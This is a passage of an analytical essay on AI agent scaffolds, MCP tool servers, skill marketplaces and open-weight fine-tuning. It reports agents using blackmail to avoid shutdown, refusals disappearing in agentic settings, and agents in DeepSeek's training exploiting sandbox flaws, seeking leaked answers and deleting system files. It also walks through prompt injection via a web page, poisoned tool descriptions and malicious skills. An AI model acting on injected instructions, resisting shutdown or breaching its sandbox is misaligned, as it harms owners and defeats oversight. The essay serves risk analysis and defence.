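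The last difference is in the model's internal processing. A scaffold can prompt a model to plan, reason at length or consult its notes, which may lead it to a different decision. This can make the model safer or more dangerous. Models trained to recall and reason about written safety rules before answering reportedly refuse more harmful requests and take fewer covert actions.

Some of their evidence is about ability, such as a scaffold that raised success at an arithmetic game from about 7% to 74%. Such results show that a scaffold can change what a model does, but not that it can make the model less honest or more willing to cause harm.

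The more relevant evidence compares how models behave in chat and as agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, without any jailbreak. Kumar and colleagues found the same with agents that operate a web browser. In a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, standard training on human ratings made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Lynch and colleagues report that agents built on models from all the leading providers used blackmail to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of cases. That figure covers only agents, so it can't show how much the scaffold contributed.

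According to Starace's summary, a 2026 study by Gringras ran 62,808 tests on six leading models in four configurations and found that scaffolds had little effect on measured safety as long as the test format stayed the same. Some of the apparent difference between chat and agents may therefore come from changing the form of the question, for example from multiple choice to free text. This weakens the claim that merely putting a model in a scaffold makes it less safe, but developers still have a problem because people who build agents change the format too.

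Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and leave open whether scaffold-generalization is true. Their criticism applies mostly to questionnaires, and a developer that tests complete agents avoids much of it. But they extend the argument to training. Safety training has mostly rewarded good answers to short prompts, so good behaviour may not carry over when the model runs as an agent. They recommend training the model inside a scaffold instead. It might still behave badly in a different scaffold, and other people build most of the scaffolds it will run in.

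I find no direct test of that last step in their paper: none

 of the studies described above trained a model in one scaffold and then measured its behaviour in another. Such an experiment would tell developers more than another comparison of chat with agents.

### What developers test and publish

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first framework setting out when a model needs stronger safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and together these have served as a foundation for laws such as California's SB-53 and the EU AI Act.

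Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* show how a developer's rules can allow for later improvements in a model's abilities. They set thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needed stronger safeguards before release. A 2025 version let the company release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which left a margin for anything the tests had missed.

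The discussion of *anthropic rewrote its rsp*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows a developer relying on the margin. Under the policy at the time, Anthropic ran a full assessment if six months had passed since the last one or if effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown more than fourfold. A member of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team conceded in the discussion that there had been "significant under-elicitation", meaning that the testers had not brought out everything the model could do. But the employee wrote that the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have pushed it past them.

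Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they studied improve a model by more than a fourfold increase in compute would. An outsider's scaffold could therefore improve a model at some task by more than the amount that would have prompted a new assessment if the improvement had come from training. The comparison is loose, because extra compute improves a model at nearly everything, while a scaffold may help with only one kind of task. The six-month check would have caught some of these gains, but a scaffold can become popular well before then. OpenClaw went from a WhatsApp relay to 247,000 GitHub stars in a little over three months.

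Anthropic has since reorganised its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.1 (2026) covers a safety roadmap, regular Risk Reports and external review, including when reviewers get access and what their review must contain. At the end of April, version 3.2 let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request external reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. Outside reviewers could help with unfamiliar scaffolds if they brought some of their own and had time to use them.

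Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a release. A card for an agent is more useful here than a card for a model because it covers a particular set of tools and limits. OpenAI published such a card for ChatGPT Agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested this agent for jailbreaks, hallucinations, help with weapons, hacking ability and autonomy, among other things. The agent works on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, has limited network access from its terminal, and needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout.

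These results apply to an agent with those restrictions. In *Agents of Chaos*, the researchers gave their agents unrestricted shells. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Agent can't establish how the underlying model would behave with that much access and no approval step.

Most agents have no system card of their own. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Nine agents came with scores on capability benchmarks, and only four had their own system card.

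The four agents with cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, each built by the company that trained its model. None of the agents built by outsiders had a card, although most of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The share of empty safety entries was highest for business agents, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat agents.

An empty entry doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. Companies may keep results private, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments when Staufer and colleagues asked them to check the entries. The index also leaves out small projects and anything that takes programming skill to set up, so the outsiders it covers have more money and customers than most.

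No single company sees the whole agent, which is part of the difficulty. HubSpot, for example, sells software that businesses use to build agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use the software, and they can't examine the model. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure buyers and regulators.

### Can a margin cover scaffolds that nobody has built yet?

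Developers can reasonably reply that they don't need to test every scaffold. They can try to bring out the model's full ability with the best tools they have, then add a margin for what outsiders might achieve later. METR's example protocol for testing includes such a margin, and Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin before a model reaches a dangerous level.

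In symbols, let m be the best score the developer obtained, T the score at which the model becomes dangerous, and g the largest improvement that anyone is likely to add before the next test. The reply works if

m + g < T

If the threshold is 70% and the model's best score in the developer's tests is 40%, the model stays below the threshold as long as outsiders add less than 30 points to that score.

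Several of the results above support the reply more than they seem to, because they suggest that a developer who works hard to elicit a model's capabilities may leave little for others to find. Opus 4.7's 28-point gap is the difference between its best and worst scaffolds, so a developer who had tried all three would already have recorded the best score. Anthropic's version of programmatic tool calling beat the imitation by nine points. In METR's experiments, a good deal of extra work on a well-trained model added at most eight points.

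How much a developer's tests say about a model in someone else's scaffold depends on the developer trying more than one, since the best scaffold varied from model to model and nobody could have predicted it. Starace points out that running even one alternative is a cheap way to find out whether a score is sensitive to the scaffold. It makes sense to include the frameworks that outsiders already use, such as OpenClaw, because they are public and a developer can install them as easily as anyone else.

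Specialists' scaffolds are harder to anticipate. Rodionov's agent for ARC-AGI-3 beat his general one by organising the work around the structure of the games. Someone who spends months on one task, such as finding flaws in a particular kind of software, could build a scaffold around the structure of that task, while the developer has to test everything. The developer could build specialised scaffolds for the few abilities it considers most dangerous, but it would need the same expertise as the specialists.

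It is also hard to estimate g. Davidson and colleagues' gains range from about 5 to figures they regard as implausible, including 1,200,000 on one set of maths problems. METR's eight points come from GPT-4, on tasks that METR hadn't chosen for their danger. The newer experiments compare scaffolds that existed at the same time, whereas g concerns what people will build next year. To measure g, somebody would have to take a model its developer tested thoroughly at release, run it in the best scaffolds available a year later, and compare the scores.

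A rough estimate of g is enough while models are far from the threshold, as the Anthropic employee argued, and that was reasonable for the models of the time. As m approaches T, keeping a margin requires either a more exact estimate of g or protective measures that start earlier. A benchmark that models have nearly completed can't help with the estimate, because scores have almost no room to rise with a better scaffold.

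A margin also protects only against errors about what a model can do, not errors about how it will behave. The second kind matters most once a model has passed a threshold, because the developer then relies on safeguards. One of those safeguards may be the model's refusal to help with dangerous requests, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that refusals seen in chat often disappeared when the same model ran as an agent. The developer would have to test refusals in several scaffolds, with tools connected and over long tasks, before relying on them.

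## How do shared tool servers and skill libraries widen what agents can do?

A developer who tests whether a model refuses harmful requests when it has tools must choose which tools to connect. In January 2025 there were about 4,900 public tools for agents. By February 2026, Stein counted 177,436, and only about 5% came from the official servers of registered companies. An agent's owner can often add a whole set of tools by typing one command.

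Stein's tools all come from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Owners also add skills to their agents. Skills are written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

### How an agent finds and calls a shared tool

MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). The host is the application the owner uses, such as Claude Desktop, and it acts as the scaffold. For each server, the host runs a client that carries messages between the two. Servers run on the owner's machine or elsewhere on the internet.

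The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the July 2026 specification, uses a weather service as its example. When the host connects, the client sends a tools/list request. The server replies with each tool's name (here get_weather), a description in plain English, and a schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool takes (here a city name or zip code).

The host then adds the names, descriptions and schemas to the model's context, alongside the owner's request. The model needs no training on the tool because the instructions are in the prompt, so it can use a server written a year after the model was released.

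To use the tool, the model writes a tool call containing the tool's name and a city. The client sends this to the server as a tools/call request, and the server runs its own code. The result (72°F, partly cloudy) goes back through the host into the model's context. If a call fails, the server returns an explanation, for example that a departure date must be in the future, and the model can correct the date and try again.

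A server can change its list of tools at any time and notify the host, which then requests the new list. So an owner who connected a server with four tools in spring may have an agent with six by summer.

The specification recommends but does not require "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations", so an application that never asks for approval still conforms. The specification also states that the protocol can't itself enforce consent or tool safety, as TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports. The developer of the host application therefore decides which tool calls, if any, the owner can approve.

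The size of the context window has limited how many tools an agent can use well. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) note that tool descriptions, tool results and the model's reasoning all take up space in the window, so a model connected to enough servers can run out of room before it finishes. Anthropic and the internet company Cloudflare have introduced a design that mostly avoids this problem. The model writes a program that calls the tools, as in the programmatic tool calling described earlier, and the agent loads only the tool definitions relevant to the owner's request.

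Felendler and colleagues compared the two designs on ten servers with GPT models. The newer design used far fewer tokens and finished sooner, but they also identified 16 classes of attack on it. A malicious tool result could only mislead the model in the older design, whereas in the newer one, text from a tool, even an error message, can end up in code that the agent runs.

### How a skill differs from a tool

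*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides a skill into three parts. A short block of metadata describes what the skill is for, so the agent can decide whether it applies. The instructions explain how to do the task, often with example code. Supporting files may include reference documents, templates and scripts. For instance, a skill for monthly invoices might explain which folder to look in and how to name the files, and include a script that adds up the totals.

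An MCP server offers a fixed list of functions, and the host can refuse any single call. A skill instead works through tools the agent already has. Its instructions become part of the model's prompt, and its scripts run with the agent's permissions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, concludes that installing a skill gives it complete control over the agent's identity, because nothing separates the skill from the agent. This applies when the agent has no sandbox or approval step and the model follows the skill's instructions. A server installed on the owner's machine can be just as dangerous if its author is malicious, because it also runs with the owner's privileges.

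### What people have published and downloaded

Stein gathered MCP servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of servers. A language model removed entries that weren't servers, which cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388. The model then sorted the remaining servers' tools by what each one does. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or help with planning, and action tools change something outside the model. Fourteen people checked a hundred tools each and agreed with 81% of the labels.

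| Class | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching for event tickets | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Checking a website for accessibility | 13% | 3% |
| Action | Operating a computer with mouse clicks | 36% | 65% |

The figures in the table cover the whole period from November 2024 to February 2026. Over that period, the action share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65%, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. An agent with such a tool can do almost anything a person could do on a website, including tasks for which nobody has written a dedicated tool.

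Software development and other IT work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Finance, management and customer service come next, with 18% of the tools but only about 5% of downloads. Stein also used an American survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people, and found that most action tools are for medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration. Finance was the exception, with many action tools for high-stakes work. In medicine, Stein found tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions.

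AI agents now help write many of the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 69% of the AI-assisted servers. Stein looked for labels, such as a line in a project's history crediting an AI co-author, and counted a server as AI-assisted if it had even one. This method misses unlabelled help, and part of the rise may come from coding agents signing their work more often. Even so, a change this large suggests that writing a server takes much less effort than it did.

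The download figures need more caution because they exist for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and record installations, not calls. An installation counts the same whether a developer tries the server once or a company uses it daily. The figures also exclude private servers and connectors that people switch on inside a chat app. The downloads lean more towards programmers than usage counts from Smithery, where IT tools made up 80% of use.

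To calculate the action share, Stein also assumed that each installation of a server counted as one use of every tool on it. A browser server with twenty separate tools for clicking, typing and scrolling therefore adds twenty uses to the action total each time it is installed, even if the agent only reads pages. The rise from 27% to 65% is good evidence that people increasingly install servers that can act, but weaker evidence about how often their agents take actions.

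### An agent made from three ordinary servers

According to the Model Context Protocol's design principles, servers should be "extremely easy to build" and easy to combine. Each author can therefore write a server for one purpose without knowing which other servers an agent will use.

Suppose the manager of a packaging business connects three servers to an agent. One fetches web pages, another reads files in the company's contracts folder, and the third sends email. The manager asks the agent to check whether a supplier's published prices match the contract and to email any differences to a colleague, Maria.

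The host collects the tool lists, and the model now has fetch_page, list_files, read_file and send_mail in its context. It fetches the supplier's price page, lists the files, reads the contract, compares the two and sends Maria a message. Nobody wrote a tool for checking contracts. In the notation introduced earlier, where B(a) is the set of things a system could do with affordances a,

B(web, files, mail) ⊋ B(web) ∪ B(files) ∪ B(mail)

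The agent can do things with all three servers that it couldn't do with any one of them.

Now suppose the supplier's page contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to send a copy of the current contract to an outside address "for verification". If the model follows it, every server still works as its author intended. The web server fetches the requested page, the file server reads a file the owner allowed it to read, and the mail server receives a recipient and some text from a properly logged-in user. MCP is designed to keep servers from reading the whole conversation or seeing into one another. This protects the owner's privacy, but it also means the mail server can't detect that the address came from a stranger's web page.

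Only the host handles all the pieces. Under the specification, the host should show the owner what it is about to send, and the manager might then notice the odd address. Even if the manager had inspected each server beforehand, they might have found nothing wrong with any of them.

No author could have tested this combination except by luck, because Stein's 19,388 servers can form about 1.2 trillion different sets of three. The model's developer doesn't choose the combination unless it also makes the host, and MCP doesn't require anyone to tell the developer what was chosen. A developer that hosts the model can see the tool descriptions in each request, but only once the agent is already running.

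### Faulty servers

All three servers in the example were sound, but many real ones may not be. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) used automatic analysers to scan 222 MCP servers written in Python, each with more than 100 stars on GitHub. The analysers flagged at least one security weakness in 191 of them (86%), and 15,962 weaknesses in all.

Missing authorization, where the server doesn't check whether the caller is allowed to do what it asks, was the most common problem, at 30% of the findings. Missing authentication, where the server doesn't check who the caller is, made up another 15%. SQL injection, which can let an attacker read or destroy a database by putting commands into an ordinary input, made up 7%.

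These weaknesses are unconfirmed, because the analysers scanned the code without running it. Kumar and colleagues also treated every caller as untrusted. A server that only its owner's laptop can reach may not need a login, so many of the missing checks could be harmless until someone puts the server on a network. But the sample consisted of relatively popular projects, and there's little reason to expect obscure ones to be safer.

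Some attacks are specific to agents. Because the host pastes tool descriptions into the model's context, an author can hide instructions in a description, and the model may follow them without calling the tool. An author can also publish a harmless server, wait until people trust it, and then push a malicious update. Felendler and colleagues cite research documenting both attacks, as well as a survey by Hasan and colleagues of 1,899 open-source servers, in which only three of the eight types of vulnerability were conventional software bugs.

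### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the community marketplace for OpenClaw skills. At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills on it and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. Koi Security's *ClawHavoc* (2026) attributes 335 of them to what looks like a single campaign.

The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program to install first. On a Mac, the reader had to paste a command into the terminal. The command downloaded Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to collect saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, the download was a password-protected archive, whose contents antivirus software can't scan.

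The attackers disguised their skills as ones people were likely to want. Koi counted 111 that posed as cryptocurrency tools, 57 that posed as YouTube utilities, and 29 with names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own program.

A few skills could attack without the owner installing anything extra. Two contained what looked like working code for searching Polymarket, a betting site, but one hidden line gave an attacker control of the machine during an ordinary search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, where owners keep their access keys, to an outside website.

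By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills in a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700. The count had more than doubled in about two weeks, but the malicious share had fallen to under 8%. These figures count listings, not infected machines. Koi sells protection against this kind of attack, so it benefits from alarming results, but it published the names of the original 341 skills and technical details that others could check. Unit 42 reports that Trend Micro, another security company, separately confirmed skills carrying Atomic Stealer, and that Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first weeks.

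Careless skills may be more common than malicious ones. Wang and colleagues cite a Cisco study in which 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability. That figure shouldn't be added to Koi's, since an honest author may write a vulnerable skill.

### What registries, scanning and signing have changed

Koi sent ClawHub its list of skills to remove and released Clawdex, which checks skills against a database of known malicious ones, before or after installation. The database can't identify a malicious skill that nobody has examined yet. Clawdex is also a skill itself, and Koi later found malicious skills posing as security scanners in the same marketplace, so owners have to pick the genuine one. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026), a weak source because it is an agency's blog post, also mentions a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for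 malware. Such scanners are better suited to checking programs than English text that persuades an agent to do something harmful.

In May 2026 the US National Security Agency published guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, on the gaps that need closing before anyone can safely use the protocol in security-critical settings. According to TechInformed, these include weak access controls, poor approval procedures and limited logging.

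The July version of MCP closes some of these gaps. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, a client must now verify which service issued a login before using it, and can't reuse the credentials with another service. Each request sent over the web also carries the tool's name in its header, so a company can put a gateway between its agents and the outside world to block, for example, every call to a tool that deletes records, without having to read the messages.

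Signing has made less progress. A digital signature would let a host verify who wrote a tool and whether anyone had changed it since. Researchers cited by Felendler and colleagues have proposed verified registration and integrity checks, borrowed from the registries that distribute ordinary software. The July announcement, however, lists no requirement for authors to sign their tools. The specification instructs hosts to distrust an author's claims about a tool unless they come from a trusted server, and leaves each host to decide which servers to trust. It also doesn't guarantee that two servers will have different names.

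Directories offer a narrower choice of servers. Claude's directory had more than 950 in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), compared with the roughly 19,000 Stein had found five months earlier. An organisation's administrator can now approve a connector once for everyone. This helps with the problem in the packaging example because the administrator can review all the tools that employees' agents will have, though someone running an agent at home has to do this alone.

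### What a common standard makes visible

Before MCP, people connected models to services with custom code or with plugins that worked for a single vendor. Much of that code was private, and the public code had no common format. Stein could count 177,436 tools because developers published them in the same format and public registries recorded downloads for some of them. The rise in action tools would have been much harder to detect if everyone had kept writing private integrations.

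Stein proposes that governments use this method as an early warning, and tried it in a project with the Bank of England that tracked tools for making payments. A count of public tools can show that a new kind of action is becoming popular before surveys or company reports do. The unofficial Google Calendar server, for example, appeared months before the built-in versions. When regulators see such a trend, they could ask companies for usage data on that activity.

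The method works best for narrow tools with a clear purpose, such as a server that transfers cryptocurrency. When people install a server that operates a browser, an observer learns almost nothing about what their agents will do with it, and general-purpose servers already account for half of downloads. Stein suggests monitoring skills as well, because a skill describes a specific task even when it relies on a general tool. If agents wrote their own tools as they needed them, there would be no server or skill to count.

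### The developers' part in the growth

Model developers have encouraged this growth. Anthropic created MCP, and OpenAI and Google support it in their own products. By July 2026, people and automated systems were downloading the main software kits for building MCP clients and servers nearly half a billion times a month. Anthropic reports that millions of people use the servers in its directory every day, and it gives the people who publish those servers a dashboard showing how Claude's users use them.

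The protocol's maintainers coordinate changes by publishing numbered proposals, and they now promise at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. No comparable process governs which tools people publish or which ones an agent gets. A developer can restrict the connectors in its own apps, but the standard is open, so other hosts can connect the same model to servers that no directory lists.

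## What changes when outsiders hold the model's weights?

MCP lets an agent's owner connect new tools to a model that can already write tool calls. Most open-weight models of early 2023 could not write them, but outsiders could download a model and train it to do so without asking the developer.

### Teaching a model to call tools

A language model continues the text it is given. If a model that has not been trained to use tools is given a description of a weather tool and a question about the weather in Paris, it may well write a paragraph about the French climate instead of calling the tool. Fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on many examples in which the right continuation is a tool call.

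*Hermes 2 Pro*, Nous Research's documentation for its fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3, gives a typical example. (Hermes 2 Pro is a model, unlike the Hermes agent program mentioned earlier.) The prompt describes a function that looks up temperatures, and the user asks about Paris. The model writes its call to the function between opening and closing markers, in a fixed format that the scaffold's code can read. Nous Research made each marker a single token so that a scaffold can recognise a call while the model is still writing it.

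Let x be the prompt, including the tool descriptions, and let y₁ … yₙ be the tokens of the correct call. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The training loss usually covers only the tokens the model should write, so the model learns to produce calls and not to invent tool descriptions. Errors compound over tokens as they do over the steps of a long task. If a model gives each correct token in a 20-token call a probability of 0.9, it writes the whole call correctly 12% of the time. Raising that probability to 0.99 increases the success rate to 82%.

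Outsiders can fine-tune a model without adjusting every weight. A common method called LoRA freezes each large matrix of weights W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it: W′ = W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices 16 wide, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1% as many.

One of the first such projects was *Gorilla*, from Berkeley. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's first LLaMA model to write calls that load machine-learning models from three public collections. They gathered documentation for 1,645 calls and had GPT-4 write requests that each call would satisfy. People wrote only 18 examples by hand. The released dataset has over 11,000 pairs of requests and calls. Meta introduced LLaMA in February 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *Meta debuts next-generation Llama 3 LLM series and new chatbot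 features*, 2024), and Gorilla appeared that May.

On calls from one of the collections, TorchHub, LLaMA got none right, GPT-4 got 39% and Gorilla got 59%. GPT-4's errors were mainly calls to things that didn't exist. When Patil and colleagues put the correct documentation in the prompt, GPT-4 rose to 66%, close to the 67% scored by a version of Gorilla they had trained to read documentation. The original LLaMA got only 16% with the same documentation. So a strong model mostly needed the right documentation, but LLaMA needed training to make much use of it. Patil and colleagues tested the calls Gorilla wrote but did not test running them, so Gorilla was only part of an agent.

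Closed models generated much of the training data. GPT-4 wrote the requests used to train Gorilla, and two months later *ToolLLM* (2023) used ChatGPT to generate training examples for more than 16,000 web services.

The work also got faster. Meta (2024) announced Llama 3 on 18 April 2024. Featherless' *Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3-8B* (2024), a hosting company's catalogue entry, dates Nous Research's Hermes version of the model to 30 April. If that date is right, outsiders needed 12 days. Nous Research already had much of the data because it was retraining an existing line of models.

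### Developers now train for agents themselves

Outsiders rarely need to add basic tool calling to a leading open model today. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes agent training on a scale that few outsiders could afford. DeepSeek built practice tasks from public code and from its employees' and partners' work sessions, and made mock business software for the model to operate. It then trained the model by reinforcement learning in several versions of Claude Code, in the open-source scaffolds OpenCode and Pi, and in its own harness. At its peak, the training needed millions of sandboxes at once.

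DeepSeek also tested the finished model in eight configurations from six families of scaffold, most of them built by others. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, scores ranged from 65.5% in OpenCode to 74.2% in mini-SWE. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line, they ranged from 84.1% to 90.6%. The top two scores on each benchmark came from very simple scaffolds whose only tool is a shell.

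DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities transfer well. The evidence is decent, but it isn't a clean test of unfamiliar scaffolds because the model had trained in several of the scaffolds tested. Its lowest DeepSWE score came in OpenCode, one of those it had trained in. Still, DeepSeek measured the nine-point range before release, which gives outsiders more information than most developers provide. The tests measured only ability, not whether the model behaves equally well in all eight scaffolds.

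### What outsiders' fine-tunes still add

Outsiders now mostly fine-tune models for specific kinds of long tasks, especially fixing software without supervision. The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported on GitHub. An agent has to explore the project, find the cause of the problem and write a fix that passes the project's tests.

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran four such fine-tunes and the models they came from for up to 100 steps per problem. Two of the fine-tunes, SWE-Lego and Nebius, were trained on recordings of agents working in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, using the OpenHands scores that the fine-tunes' makers reported.

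| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, before fine-tuning | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Every fine-tuned model does much worse in at least one scaffold it didn't train in, and the performance gaps between scaffolds are wider after fine-tuning than before. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude from the wider gaps that fine-tuning ties a model to the way its training scaffold works, particularly how that scaffold has it plan.

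That conclusion depends on counting in percentage points. As a share of its score, the original Qwen3-32B loses more between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent (72%) than any of the three models made from it. The fine-tunes also beat their original models in 11 of the 12 comparisons outside OpenHands. The exception was SWE-Lego in OpenCode, because OpenCode couldn't parse the format of the model's tool calls. An outsider's fine-tune therefore usually helps in other people's scaffolds too, but its published score doesn't predict how much.

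Thangarajah and colleagues then made their own fine-tune. They used a program that intercepts the traffic between a scaffold and its model to run GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, inside Claude Code, which Anthropic built for Claude. They kept recordings of 576 successful runs and trained a smaller open model on them. The smaller model's score rose from 42.8% to 52.8% in Claude Code, but by only 1.6 points, or eight problems, in OpenCode and 3.8 points in mini-swe-agent. This is the experiment that was missing earlier, training a model in one scaffold and testing it in others, but it measures ability and not safety. The work also shows that a developer can't keep its scaffold as a private advantage if customers can run other models in it.

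Gains from fine-tuning a model on one kind of work often don't carry over to other kinds. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, examined seven public fine-tunes that had gained 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. They gave each model three other tasks from Django, the project that supplies nearly half of that benchmark, and a set of programming puzzles. The fine-tunes did worse than the original models in 18 of 28 comparisons. One that had gained 30 points on SWE-bench fell from 47% to 14% at repairing broken functions.

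Many of the other changes were small, and each model had only one attempt per problem, so the count of 18 overstates the damage. Shibaev and colleagues interpret the results as showing no general change in ability, with occasional harm. Most of these fine-tunes also started from models that are now old. But a gain this narrow, like one from a specialist's scaffold, might not show up in the developer's general tests.

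### What the developer gives up

DeepSeek offers V4.1-Flash both through an API and as a download. It can keep logs, limit how fast someone sends requests, close an account or replace the model for API customers, but not for people who run the download on their own machines. If DeepSeek finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but saved copies of the old version will keep working. People who fine-tune the downloaded model can also weaken its safety training, whether or not they intend to.

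Some of DeepSeek's protections are also missing from the download. During training, agents exploited recently disclosed flaws in their sandboxes, looked for leaked answers and deleted essential system files, sometimes by accident. DeepSeek responded by restricting what each sandbox could do and which networks it could reach. Those restrictions are part of DeepSeek's training platform, so anyone who downloads the model trained there has to recreate them.

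Releasing a model's weights becomes riskier as the model becomes more capable. On ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn software flaws into working attacks, V4.1-Flash succeeded 15.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for DeepSeek's previous Flash model. In its report, DeepSeek encourages people to use such abilities responsibly. An API provider can back such a request with monitoring, but nothing backs it when people run downloaded weights themselves.

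Use of a large model is a little easier to control after its weights are released, because most people lack the hardware to run it themselves. Hermes 2 Pro runs in about 5 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home computers have. V4.1-Flash has about 750 billion parameters, including its built-in memory module, and needs about 370 gigabytes to store them even at four bits each. Most people will therefore rent it from a hosting company, which can log requests and refuse customers. But DeepSeek doesn't control those decisions, and a customer who dislikes them can move to another host.

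### How long the open-model lag delays a feature

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. It measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. An earlier Epoch study, from November 2024, put the lag at about a year.

Suppose a developer decides that its newest closed model shouldn't have some feature, such as running unattended for days with access to a bank account, and blocks outsiders from adding it. If the feature needs abilities that only the newest models have, the delay before it appears elsewhere is roughly

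D = L + a

where L is the time until an open model has the necessary abilities and a is the time outsiders need to add the feature. With L at three months and a at two weeks, withholding the feature delays it by about three and a half months. If existing open models are already good enough, L is zero and the decision buys only two weeks.

The lag differs between tasks, so an average can be misleading. By DeepSeek's own measurements, V4.1-Flash matches Anthropic's Opus 5 on DeepSWE (74.2% against 74.0%) but is far behind on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (31.2% against 51.8%), where tasks demand expert scientific knowledge. The lag would give almost no protection to a feature for everyday programming, but it might protect one that depends on scientific expertise for a good deal more than three months. The results of Shibaev and colleagues are another reason for caution, since a model can catch up on popular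 benchmarks without catching up on other work. The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their strongest models, which they are not obliged to do.

### When a modifier takes on legal duties

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission explained when somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The test is indicative and concerns training compute. If the original model took C operations to train and the modification takes M, the modifier becomes a provider when

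M > C / 3

A modifier who can't find out or estimate C uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The new provider has to document only the modification. A modifier who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on heavier duties, such as assessing and reducing those risks.

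Few fine-tunes use anywhere near this much compute. The model that Thangarajah and colleagues trained uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. Their 36,259 training samples had at most 65,536 tokens each, for a total of at most 2.4 billion. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the data took at most 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The lower of the Commission's two fallback figures, a third of 10²³, is almost 800 times as much. Yet the fine-tune raised the model's score in Claude Code by ten points.

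Modifiers of larger models must use more compute before they become providers. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens with about 16 billion active parameters, which comes to roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations before any agent training. A modifier would need more than 10²⁴ operations to become a provider, which a company could afford but a hobbyist could not.

Building a scaffold involves no training, so M is zero for somebody who gives a model a shell, a memory and a bank account. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems can still apply, because they depend on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants. But a general-purpose assistant may fall outside those rules. A compute threshold is easy to apply and spares small projects a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how much an outsider has changed what an agent can do.

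### The case for open weights

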